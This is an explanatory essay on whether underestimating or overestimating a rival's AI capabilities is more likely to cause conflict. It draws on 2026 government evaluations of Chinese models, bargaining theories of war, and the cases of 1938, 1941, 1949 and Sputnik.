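# Whether underestimating or overestimating a rival's AI is more likely to lead to conflict

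## What can be misjudged about a rival's AI, and what counts as destabilizing

States and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) act on estimates of how capable their rivals' systems are, and these estimates shape budgets, export restrictions and war plans. They can underestimate or overestimate a rival's current capabilities, its speed of progress or how close it is to a milestone. Either error might lead to conflict. A state that underestimates its rival may start a conflict it cannot win, while one that overestimates its rival may arm or attack in response to a threat that does not exist. The question matters most for the United States and China, which lead AI development.

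In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how far V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trailed the best American models. DeepSeek's own results showed it matching American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and found that it matched an American model about eight months old. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so the disagreement came largely from the choice of tasks. An official deciding whether to tighten export controls, speed up a military programme or do nothing could reasonably choose differently if the gap were eight months rather than two.

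### Four things an estimate can get wrong

The official's number covers only the models' present level, and even estimating that takes several steps. CAISI treats models like students and tasks like exam questions. A model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when capability and difficulty match. Fitting this formula to all the results gives each model a single score, and the lag is roughly the age of the American model with the same score. V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28, against 1,260 for GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison. That difference gives GPT-5.5 more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. Five months later, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap between the two countries'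 top models at around 3 percent. Similar gaps can look alarming or trivial depending on whether they are expressed in months, odds or percentages, so nobody can call an estimate too high or too low without knowing its unit and the test behind it.

The level also varies by subject. In June 2026 the Beijing company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall abilities resembled those of an American model from the previous December, but its ability to find and exploit security flaws resembled that of an American model from February. An analyst who quoted the overall lag of six months would have underestimated the rival's ability in cyber operations, which lagged by four months.

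A state can measure a rival's current AI capabilities correctly and still misjudge how fast they are improving. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found two Chinese open-weight models (models whose internal parameters anyone can download) four and five months behind on a set of cyber tasks, compared with lags of six to ten months in its 2025 tests. It warned that this did not predict whether later open-weight models would match the jump that the newest American models had just made. One of those was Claude Mythos Preview, which the American developer Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because it could build complete cyber exploits by itself. On a test of exploit-building, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21 percent and Mythos Preview 57 percent. By the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced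 cyber capabilities*, that Zhipu's next model had strong capabilities of the same kind. Anyone who had measured the gap correctly in July but expected it to take a year to close would have underestimated the speed of progress.

Two publications from the same week in November 2026 show how easily a rival's current capability can be confused with its direction. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that Chinese models are no longer a safe six months behind in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Both can be right, because the committees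 were describing current cyber capability and Ahmed was describing where the whole field is heading.

A government may also care less about today's models than about how close its rival is to a milestone, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Estimates of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The political scientist Sarah Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. These estimates differ partly because the editors let each contributor define AGI. Knowing a rival's current capabilities and rate of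 progress is also not enough to predict the date, because past progress is a poor guide if AI systems come to do much of the work of AI research.

Finally, a government can misjudge the military or economic effect of reaching the milestone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that destabilizing advances in AI could rupture the balance of power, and they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They fear a decisive advantage, one large enough for a state to impose its will on its rivals. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would provide such an advantage against a nuclear power. A defender can use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and cut its systems off from outside networks, and the attacker can never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. If Fearon is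 right, a government could predict the exact year its rival reaches AGI and still badly overestimate what the rival could do with it.

A government can overestimate one aspect of a rival's AI while underestimating another. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, describes two hypothetical mistakes. In one, Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when the chips are for a nationwide cloud service. In the other, American spies fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory has adopted a powerful new model architecture. A government that made both mistakes would overestimate the speed of its rival's build-up and underestimate the models that come out of it. The claim that Washington underestimates China is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which aspect of China's AI is meant.

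### Bias, uncertainty and the threshold for action

Two analysts with the same best guess about a rival's AI can lead a government to opposite decisions if they differ in uncertainty, the width of the range of values an observer thinks possible. Suppose analyst A thinks the rival is 5, 6 or 7 months behind, and analyst B thinks it is 0, 6 or 12 months behind, with each analyst treating the three values as equally likely. Both estimates average six months. The government will start an emergency programme if it sees at least a one-in-four chance that the rival is within two months of parity. It would start the programme on B's estimate, which puts that chance at one in three, but not on A's, which puts it at zero.

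Bias is an error in the same direction across many estimates. Suppose analyst C estimates "8, 9 or 10 months" for one new model after another, while later tests keep showing six. C is as confident as A but underestimates the rival by three months every time. One bad estimate wouldn't reveal this bias, because it might be bad luck. More test results would narrow B's range, but they would do little for C if C kept interpreting them the same way.

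Both problems turn up in real assessments. When UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026, they could run only some of their usual tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) openly states the resulting uncertainty. It gives the model's overall cyber score a wider margin of error than other models' scores because the score rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was also open about its uncertainty when it estimated that China was 3 to 12 months behind the American frontier, according to a Chinese summary of its report, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026).

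Developers' claims about their own models look more like bias. DeepSeek's tests made V4 Pro look about six months more advanced than CAISI's tests did. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between two recent Claude models, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than an older Claude model on an unpublished software-engineering test. These are only two cases, but both developers rated their models higher than CAISI did, and they have an obvious commercial motive to do so. A foreign ministry that took such claims at face value would tend to overestimate a rival's AI. CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before it saw the results, which kept it from picking tasks to suit a conclusion, but those benchmarks could still favour one country's models.

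In her contribution to Kreps and colleagues, Kreps argues that uncertainty about rivals drives miscalculation more than capability does, and that a quick and fairly open race to AGI would be safer than a long, murky one. Brundage, by contrast, sees speed as the problem, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety. If Kreps is right, a government could remove all bias from its estimates and still face much of the risk of miscalculation.

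False alarms and missed warnings are a different kind of error. A false alarm occurs when a government acts against a threat that does not exist, and a missed warning when it fails to act against a real one. Both depend on the government's threshold for action as well as on the estimate. If analyst B is exactly right that there is a one-in-three chance the rival has drawn level, a government with a threshold of one in four acts every time, and two alarms in three are false. With the same estimate but a threshold of one in two, it never acts, and one time in three it misses a rival that has drawn level.

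A long record of false alarms therefore does not prove that a government's analysts overestimate the rival, since they may be unbiased but work for a nervous government. An overestimate also does no harm of this kind if it still places the rival far short of the line. With AI, it is often unclear where the line is. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the red lines a sabotage threat would need are ill-defined and impossible to monitor. Without an agreed line, two governments could have the same facts about a data centre, including what it was training, and still disagree over whether an alarm was false.

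### What counts as destabilizing

In AI Frontiers' worst case of a missed warning, China is first to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, and soon has no equal as a power. That would be a catastrophe for the United States, but it might happen without a war. Losing a race and fighting a war are separate harms, and an error can raise the risk of one while lowering the risk of the other.

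Strategists further divide the risk of war into arms-race instability and crisis instability, either of which can occur without the other. In arms-race instability, each side's build-up gives the other a reason to build more. In crisis instability, each side gains by striking first once a confrontation has begun.

A state may also attack first for two different reasons. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even though the rival is not about to attack. An example would be bombing a data centre because it might train a decisive model in two years' time. A pre-emptive attack is meant to forestall a strike that the attacker believes is imminent, such as disabling a rival's command network because its missiles seem about to launch. The case for prevention rests on forecasts of how fast the rival's AI will advance, which milestones it will reach and what effects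 they will have. The case for pre-emption rests on what the rival can do now and what it intends, and even a perfect estimate of its AI would not settle what it intends.

An error can therefore worsen one kind of instability and ease another. If a state overestimates its rival's military AI and builds up its own military, the rival responds and the arms race gets worse. In a confrontation over Taiwan, the same belief might make the state back down because it expects to lose. But if it also believes that moving first with AI gives an advantage, the overestimate pushes it towards striking early. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack, even if the fear is unfounded.

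Underestimates can also make war either less or more likely. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and this complacency may make preventive war less likely, since few leaders would risk a nuclear exchange to stop something they do not believe in. The same article describes how two sides might go to war, each believing its chances are good, a danger that grows when each underestimates the other.

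### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Nuclear weapons are hardware that other states can see and count, and arms-control treaties relied on that. AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting". Much of what makes a model capable is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Commercial firms own most of it, so a government may not have a full picture even of its own country's progress.

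Some of the inputs are visible, since data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. Kreps suggests that outsiders could track energy use and compute, the computing power used to train and run models. But inputs only roughly indicate results, because a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data gets more out of the same chips. AI Frontiers gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials from both the Biden and the Trump administrations. Anyone judging China's AI by its chips alone would have underestimated it. In the cloud-service example, the same method leads to an overestimate.

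Outsiders can learn more about a model once it is released. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, a closer inspection than most weapons ever get from a rival, but it cannot do that with a model a Chinese company has not released. Chinese analysts face the same obstacle with withheld American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A comparison of released models leaves out any that either side has withheld, including some frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models in existence at a given time.

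Deception may make a rival's AI even harder to judge, and it could lead to either overestimates or underestimates. A company with a product to sell has reason to exaggerate, and a state that fears sabotage has reason to look weaker than it is. AI Frontiers expects that governments might spread false information to look weaker. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts the common assumption, which it calls "threshold observability", that great powers will see the scale and speed of a rival's progress clearly enough to recognise the critical point before superintelligence arrives.

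The leader and the laggard can each misjudge the other, and they fear different things. A leader that overestimates the laggard believes its lead, the distance between the most advanced developer and a rival, is disappearing, and may try to protect it with export controls or force. If it underestimates the laggard, it may relax too soon. A laggard that overestimates the leader may think the leader is months from a decisive advantage and that now is the last chance to prevent it. If it underestimates the leader, it may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

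According to AI Frontiers, American laboratories are easier to spy on because their security is lax, while Chinese laboratories are harder to penetrate but release many of their models openly. If so, the United States should know China's released models fairly well and its upcoming ones poorly, while China may learn about some American models before the public does. Each side must also guess what the other believes. A state that knows it is years from superintelligence might still strike first if it thought its rival wrongly saw it as close and was about to attack.

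## Misjudged strength as a cause of war: overconfidence and excessive caution

The idea that misjudged strength leads to war is much older than AI. Its best-known version comes from *The Causes of War* (1973), the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey's study of three centuries of wars. He argued that when two states agree about which of them is stronger, the weaker one usually gives way without a fight, but when they disagree, neither gives way. According to the Hoover Institution's review of the book, Blainey was most struck by how often leaders were optimistic at the start of a war. *The Paradoxes of War*, Lehmann's review of the 2025 edition, calls Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine a classic example, because Vladimir Putin expected it to be over in weeks.

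Optimism of this kind usually involves underestimating the rival. Military strength is relative, so a state that overrates its own army makes the same mistake about who would win as one that underrates its enemy's. The political scientist Jack Levy made this point in *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983), where he also distinguished errors about a rival's capabilities from errors about its intentions. He thought misjudging the adversary's military capability was the most likely of these errors to play a critical part in the outbreak of war.

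### From an underestimate to a war

If state A underestimates state B, it overrates its own chance of winning a war. It therefore demands more from B, or concedes less, than it otherwise would. B knows its own strength better and rejects the demand. A assumes that B is bluffing, or calculates that it would gain more by fighting than by settling for less, and goes to war. A can go on believing that B is weak until the first battle, so the sequence doesn't depend on any sudden revelation.

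The process leading from overconfidence to war can also stop at several points. A may expect to win and still decide that the prize is not worth fighting for, which is why Levy argues that overconfidence leads to war only if leaders think the war would be both easy and beneficial. A might try economic pressure instead. B might give in, even to an unreasonable demand, to avoid fighting.

Levy cites a count of interstate wars since 1816 in which the side that started the war lost 30 to 35 percent of the time. But not all of those losers had misjudged the odds. The political scientist Robert Jervis points out in *War and Misperception* (1988) that a state may knowingly take a bad gamble because it thinks peace would be worse. He believes Japan did so in 1941. Its leaders overestimated their chances against the United States, but they might well have attacked even without expecting to win, because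 the alternative was to give up their domination of China.

### A bargain with numbers

James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AGI would give a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why two rational states would ever fight when both could avoid the costs of war by making a deal beforehand. He imagined two states dividing $100. Either can go to war for the whole sum, which costs each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus the $20 cost), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain that it will win, each values war at $80, and satisfying both would take $160, which is more than the $100 they have to divide.

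With these figures, a state that puts its chance of victory at p will accept no less than 100p − 20 dollars. If the other state puts its own chance at r, the two together require 100(p + r) − 40 dollars, which is more than $100 only if p + r is greater than 1.4. If the states agreed on the odds, p + r would be exactly 1. Because war is costly to both, they can therefore be fairly overconfident and still have a deal available that both would accept.

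| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of its chance | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Can they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $30 | $30 | Yes, with $40 to spare |
| 70% | 70% | $50 | $50 | Only on an even split |
| 75% | 75% | $55 | $55 | No |
| 25% | 50% | $5 | $30 | Yes, with $65 to spare |

If only A misjudges the odds, a deal that both sides prefer to war exists, but A may not offer it. Suppose the true odds are even and B knows this, but A puts its own chance of winning at 75 percent. A then thinks B has a 25 percent chance, which would make war worth only $5 to B, and expects B to settle for $10. So A demands $90. B refuses because it will not take less than $30. Both would have preferred a split of $60 for A and $40 for B to war, but A never offers it because it thinks it can get more.

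### Why the two sides don't correct each other

A and B could avoid this by comparing what they know. Fearon argues that two rational states with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one knows something the other does not. He accepts that real leaders also disagree because nationalism clouds their judgement or because war is too complicated to predict, but he treats those as limits on their rationality. He argues that rational states still withhold knowledge that would reveal a deal because each has reasons to mislead the other. A weak state may pretend to be strong to get better terms, so its rival discounts what it says, and a strong state may hide its strength because revealing it would help the enemy prepare.

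Russia and Japan went to war in 1904 after a disagreement of this kind. Japan was willing to compromise, but Russian leaders underestimated it. They were almost certain that they would win, and they refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan, which went on to win the war, had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its own army. According to Fearon, it could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its troops, and explaining its war plan would have reduced its chance of winning.

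Fearon argues, contrary to Blainey, that two states can agree about their relative strength and still fight. State A may know the military balance exactly but misjudge how much state B would suffer to keep a territory. A larger demand gains A more if B gives way but makes B more likely to fight, and a rational A will often accept some of that risk. A learns little by asking B, because B would claim to be determined whether or not it was. In July 1914 Germany's foreign secretary expected "some blustering" from Russia over Serbia, and Russian warnings did little to change German minds. Fearon also attributes some wars to commitment problems, in which states cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

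Erik Gartzke objects in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Many rivals hide information from each other and stay at peace. Gartzke compares explaining why a particular dispute ended in war to explaining why a coin landed heads. If he is right, underestimating a rival raises the odds of war, but nobody can predict which underestimate will lead to war.

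### When an overestimate keeps the peace

In Fearon's example, overestimating the rival makes agreement easier. Suppose the true odds are even but A puts its own chance of winning at 25 percent. War then looks worth only $5 to A, so it will accept almost any offer. A may get a poor deal, but it has no reason to fight. Blainey reached a similar conclusion from history. According to the Hoover Institution's review, he found that war is unlikely if neither side is confident of victory. In his lecture notes *What Were They Thinking?*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera agrees that misperception sometimes prevents war, but he thinks it more often makes war likelier.

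Van Evera also counts false pessimism, a state's mistaken belief that it cannot defend itself, as a cause of war. Levy writes that it can lead to war through an arms race or by making the state so conciliatory that its rival concludes it will never fight. In the $100 example, B would take its good deal and then demand more. A's overestimate of B's strength would have led B to underestimate A's resolve, so B would be surprised if A finally decided to resist.

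Jervis had described this danger, and an opposite one, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), and later called them the World War II model and the spiral model. In the World War II model, an aggressor underestimates other states' willingness to fight and takes encouragement from their offers of compromise. In the spiral model, which he associates with the First World War, two states exaggerate each other's hostility, and threats meant to prevent a war make it more likely. Firmness would help against the aggressor but do harm in the spiral, so a government has to know which situation it is in. It can't find this out by measuring the rival's strength, because both models are about what the rival wants.

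### Germany in 1941 and Britain in 1938

Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union is a standard example of a disastrous underestimate. German army planners expected to face about 200 Soviet divisions. On 11 August 1941, seven weeks into the invasion, the army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, noted in his diary that the Germans had already counted 360. The planners had underestimated both the size of the Red Army and how quickly it could raise new divisions from reservists.

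Historians disagree about whether an accurate count of Soviet tanks would have stopped the invasion, and Hitler's own statements conflict. The tank general Heinz Guderian wrote in his memoirs that Hitler told him in August 1941 that he would probably not have started the war if he had believed Guderian's pre-war figure for Soviet tanks. But in June 1942, in a secretly recorded conversation with the Finnish commander Gustaf Mannerheim, Hitler said he would have invaded anyway. Historians who emphasize his ideology and his desire for land in the east tend to believe the later statement. Levy reports that most scholars think Hitler's course made the war as a whole inevitable, despite his miscalculations.

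The invasion also fits the bargaining account poorly, because Hitler attacked without first making a demand that Stalin could have accepted or refused. His underestimate of the Red Army mattered because it made conquest look easy. Russia in 1904 is a better example of a state that asked for too much because it thought its rival was weak.

British planners made the opposite mistake about the German air force. In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the cabinet on military planning, worked with an estimate that 60 days of bombing would kill 600,000 people in Britain. German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 civilians there in all of the Second World War. The planners had overestimated both the weight of bombs German aircraft could deliver and the number of people each ton would kill.

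In September 1938 Hitler threatened war over the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. That month General Hellmuth Felmy, who led the planning for an air war against Britain, reported that the German air force lacked the means to defeat Britain. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, did not know this. On 24 September he told his cabinet that as he flew home over London he had imagined a German bomber on the same course. Six days later he signed the Munich agreement, which gave Hitler the territory without a war.

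The overestimate helped restrain Britain at Munich, but Britain and Germany were at war eleven months later. Munich may also have encouraged Hitler to misjudge Britain in turn. According to Jervis, Hitler doubted in the summer of 1939 that Britain would fight. Jervis explains in *Deterrence and Perception* that even when Hitler did expect Britain to fight, he thought it would make peace once he had defeated Poland. This is the danger Levy describes, in which one state's caution makes its rival bolder.

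Historians dispute how much the fear of bombing influenced Chamberlain. He may have decided on appeasement for other reasons and found the gloomy estimates convenient. Historians also disagree about whether the delay helped Britain. Chamberlain's defenders argue that it gave the country time to build the radar stations and modern fighters it relied on in 1940. His critics reply that Germany rearmed too, and took over Czechoslovakia's weapons and arms factories. Jervis thinks that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought much earlier, when they had the advantage and might have won quickly. On that view, overestimating Germany delayed the war and made it larger.

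The historical record probably omits many overestimates that kept the peace. War exposed the German error of 1941 within weeks. If Hitler had been satisfied with the Sudetenland, the British might never have discovered how badly they had overestimated his bombers. Jervis notes that scholars study conflict more than peace, and that when pessimism keeps a state out of a war, nobody can check whether the pessimism was justified. A list of wars will therefore include many underestimates but none of the overestimates that prevented a war.

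### What carries over to AI

Governments in 1938 had little experience of bombers being used against a great power, and governments today are in a similar position with AI, since the United States and China have never fought each other with it. This makes it much harder to predict from an estimate of a rival's AI who would win a war. Divisions are at least units of fighting strength, but no formula converts an eight-month lag between AI models into a chance of winning a war over Taiwan. The Hoover Institution's review lists Blainey's seven influences on relative strength, which include national unity, the behaviour of outside powers and the personalities of leaders. AI has little direct bearing on most of the seven. Underestimating a rival's AI will make a government overconfident only to the extent that it expects AI to decide the war.

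Leaders may well expect that and be wrong. In Fearon's example, though, overrating AI would not by itself prevent a deal. If Washington and Beijing both overrated AI and agreed that the United States was ahead, Washington's estimate of its chances would go up and Beijing's would go down by the same amount, so the two would still add up to 100 percent. A deal would be harder to reach if each thought it was ahead, perhaps because one judged by its best models and the other by how widely its army and factories used AI.

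It is also doubtful that each side knows its own strength. Japan in 1904 had a good idea of what its army could do, but no general staff knows how its AI would perform against a major power that was also using AI. Sharing information might therefore do little to settle a disagreement, because two staffs could see the same test results and still disagree about how a war would go. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might be weaker than it thinks when it enters a confrontation, because its rival's cyberattacks have already compromised it without its knowledge.

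Fearon's argument applies well where states do have secrets about AI. A state whose AI had found a way to disable a rival's command network could use this in bargaining if the rival believed it, but to prove it, the state might have to reveal the flaw, which the rival would then repair. Japan had the same problem with its war plan. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, includes private information among the reasons states might fight before one of them develops superintelligence, but puts more weight on commitment problems.

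Nuclear weapons greatly change these calculations. If war in Fearon's example cost each side $90 instead of $20, even two states certain of victory would each value it at only $10, and almost any division of the $100 would be better. For this reason, Jervis found it hard to see how the kinds of error that had led to past wars could lead to one between the United States and the Soviet Union. AI could weaken this protection if leaders believed it would let them destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could retaliate. If each side thought AI had cut its own costs back to $20, both would again value a war they were sure of winning at $80. Van Evera argues in *Causes of War* that real first-strike advantages are rare but that policymakers often believe in them. Underestimating a rival's ability to hide and protect its nuclear weapons could therefore be more dangerous than underestimating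 its AI models.

The restraint that comes from overestimating a rival may be less reliable with AI than it was in 1938. Chamberlain could give way because the territory belonged to someone else and he hoped the settlement would last. A government that fears a rival's AI may have no such hope if it expects the rival to be far stronger in a year or two. Jervis considered military optimism especially dangerous in a state that thinks it can win now, sees little chance of a diplomatic settlement and expects its military position to get worse. He suggested that pessimism about the future can even produce optimism about fighting now, because leaders who dread the future want to believe they have a way out. A government that overestimates how fast a rival's AI is improving might therefore underestimate how well the rival could fight today.

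## Surprise: what happens when an underestimate is exposed

In the bargaining account of war, an underestimate does its harm while it lasts, because a state that thinks its rival is weak asks for too much. Another argument places the harm at the moment the error ends. A government may discover in peacetime, from a weapons test or the release of an AI model, that it has underestimated its rival, and then do something rash. The argument has five premises:

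1. An underestimate can grow for years without anyone noticing, because few people check on a threat they think is distant.
2. A single event then reveals the whole error at once.
3. Leaders conclude that their other estimates of the rival are probably too low as well.
4. They believe they have little time to respond.
5. They therefore respond more strongly than the facts justify, perhaps with force.

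If all five hold, an underestimate could be more dangerous than an overestimate, because a government that has always thought its rival strong has already been preparing and gets no such shock. The United States has had three famous surprises of this kind: the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the Sputnik satellite in 1957 and DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025.

### The Soviet bomb of 1949

American predictions of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became less accurate as the date approached. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces these predictions through Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reports. In October 1946, CIA analysts expected the Soviet Union to be able to produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before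 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

The analysts had based their estimate on uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys showed no rich ore in the Soviet Union, and the United States and Britain had taken control of the best sources elsewhere and restricted exports of ore-processing equipment. The analysts reasoned that a country so short of ore could not build a bomb quickly. They did not know that by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals.

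CIA analysts did have evidence that something was wrong with their estimate. A chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the whole of the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for that much calcium was making uranium metal, and it was enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts considered this in June 1947 but decided that the Soviet Union could not have enough ore for a programme that size. In July 1948 the agency told President Harry Truman, in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that a year earlier the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress. By then the agency also believed that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had thought, but it did not change its estimated date for the first Soviet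 bomb.

The first premise is therefore only half right about 1949. The error did grow, but anyone who took the calcium seriously could have seen the error. Steury suggests that the analysts, most of whom were scientists, trusted geological data more than reports from spies. They were also busy with other subjects. The office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none of them was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

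On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris. Burr (2009), who collected the declassified records for the National Security Archive, notes that the detection system had raised 111 earlier alarms, all with natural causes. Scientists spent the next two and a half weeks confirming that this one came from a nuclear test. On 20 September, with the debris already in American laboratories, CIA analysts produced another paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

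Officials disagreed about how large the error had been. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee in October that it was only a few months, which was roughly true if he counted from the earliest possible date. The most probable date was nearly four years away, and if Senator Eugene Milliken was using that one, he was fair to call the error a "very bad mis-estimate". The analysts' wide range did little to soften the surprise.

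### Did Washington overcorrect?

Some analysts almost immediately began overestimating Soviet capabilities instead. In early October 1949, Burr reports, Air Force intelligence estimated that Soviet bombers could already drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States and fly home. Even two years later, the Soviet Union could have delivered only a few bombs, and large-scale production did not start until 1953. This is what the third premise predicts, but the Air Force was also competing with the Army and Navy for money, which gave it a reason to produce a frightening estimate.

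Other analysts hardly changed their minds. In July 1950, five months after British police arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs for passing atomic secrets to Moscow, the CIA still believed that spying on the American bomb project had not helped the Soviet Union. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the timing of the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, shocked Washington again. Washington would probably have been less surprised if it had concluded from the 1949 test that all its estimates of Soviet science were too low.

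The policy response began quickly. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) traced the debate over a hydrogen bomb to a memorandum he had sent his fellow Atomic Energy Commissioners after Truman announced the Soviet test. In January 1950, Truman decided to pursue the weapon, against the advice of the commission's scientific advisers. *America's Cold Warrior* recounts that he also ordered a review of American strategy in light of the Soviet bomb.

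The review produced *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council paper completed in April 1950. It described the Soviet threat as "more immediate than had previously been estimated" and called for a rapid military build-up and better intelligence. It treated 1954 as the year of greatest danger because by then the Soviet Union might be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack.

Truman still wanted to hold down defence spending, according to Air Force Magazine (2000). The large increases came only after North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. That December Truman approved a four-year build-up and declared a national emergency, and by 1953 military spending had more than doubled as a share of the economy. The CIA abolished the office that had made the estimates, but by then the agency had also failed to foresee the Korean War.

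It is hard to say how much of this response was due to surprise. Truman announced that the Soviet Union had the bomb, and the underestimate explains only the shock that it had come so early. If the CIA had correctly predicted a Soviet bomb in 1949, Truman would still have faced a nuclear-armed rival, and he might have approved the hydrogen bomb sooner. The fifth premise also requires that he overreacted, which is not obvious. The Soviet Union tested its own thermonuclear device nine months after the first American test, so a slower American programme might have come second.

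### The preventive war Truman rejected

The surprise could have led to war only by persuading people who did not already favour one. Some Americans had wanted to attack the Soviet Union well before it had a bomb. In September 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, suggested considering an attack on Soviet research facilities if Moscow refused international control of atomic weapons. In June 1948 the Air War College concluded that only military action before the Soviet Union developed such weapons would bring lasting security. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study of preventive and pre-emptive attack, these advocates were always a small minority, and there is no sign that their number grew immediately after the Soviet test.

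The argument for preventive war resurfaced with the Korean War. In 1950, *Time*'s *Background For War* set out the case that the American advantage would never be greater and would probably shrink, because once the Soviet Union had a couple of hundred bombs, it could destroy American industry no matter how many bombs the United States had. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes an August 1950 speech in which the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the United States should be willing to start a war to compel others to cooperate for peace. Shortly afterwards, General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him.

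By then the National Security Council had considered a preventive war and rejected it. Truman agreed, writing in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." The council thought that an atomic attack would do great damage but would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It expected a long war that Western Europe's free institutions would not survive. It also expected a surprise attack to be "morally corrosive" at home and to make a stable peace harder to build afterwards.

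The council made an exception for a Soviet attack that was on its way or about to begin. It observed that modern weapons made striking first more valuable, and it wanted American forces ready to strike, if possible, before a Soviet blow arrived. The Soviet bomb therefore made a pre-emptive attack more thinkable, though it did not persuade Washington to fight a preventive war. This crisis instability would have come with the Soviet bomb even if the CIA had got the date right.

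The underestimate may even have helped keep the peace before 1949. Groves and the Air War College both wanted to act while the United States still had its monopoly. If the CIA had told Truman during the Berlin blockade of 1948 that the monopoly would end the following summer, Groves and the college could have argued that this was the last chance to act. Instead, Truman thought the monopoly would probably last until 1953. He might well have refused anyway, since most objections to a preventive war did not depend on the date. Still, the surprise argument leaves out any restraint an underestimate produces before it is exposed.

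The Korean War began ten months after the test. Burr writes that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's plan to invade the South. But the bomb had this effect by making Stalin more confident in his own side, and he would have had the same bomb even if American analysts had predicted it perfectly. The war is therefore weak evidence that surprise leads to conflict, though it is evidence that new weapons can.

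### Sputnik, a surprise mainly to the public

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. American intelligence had anticipated the launch. VOA reports that the CIA estimated in December 1955 that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that it could do so before the end of that year. According to the CIA, its scientific analysts reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent. They also pointed out that a country able to launch a satellite could build missiles that would reach the United States.

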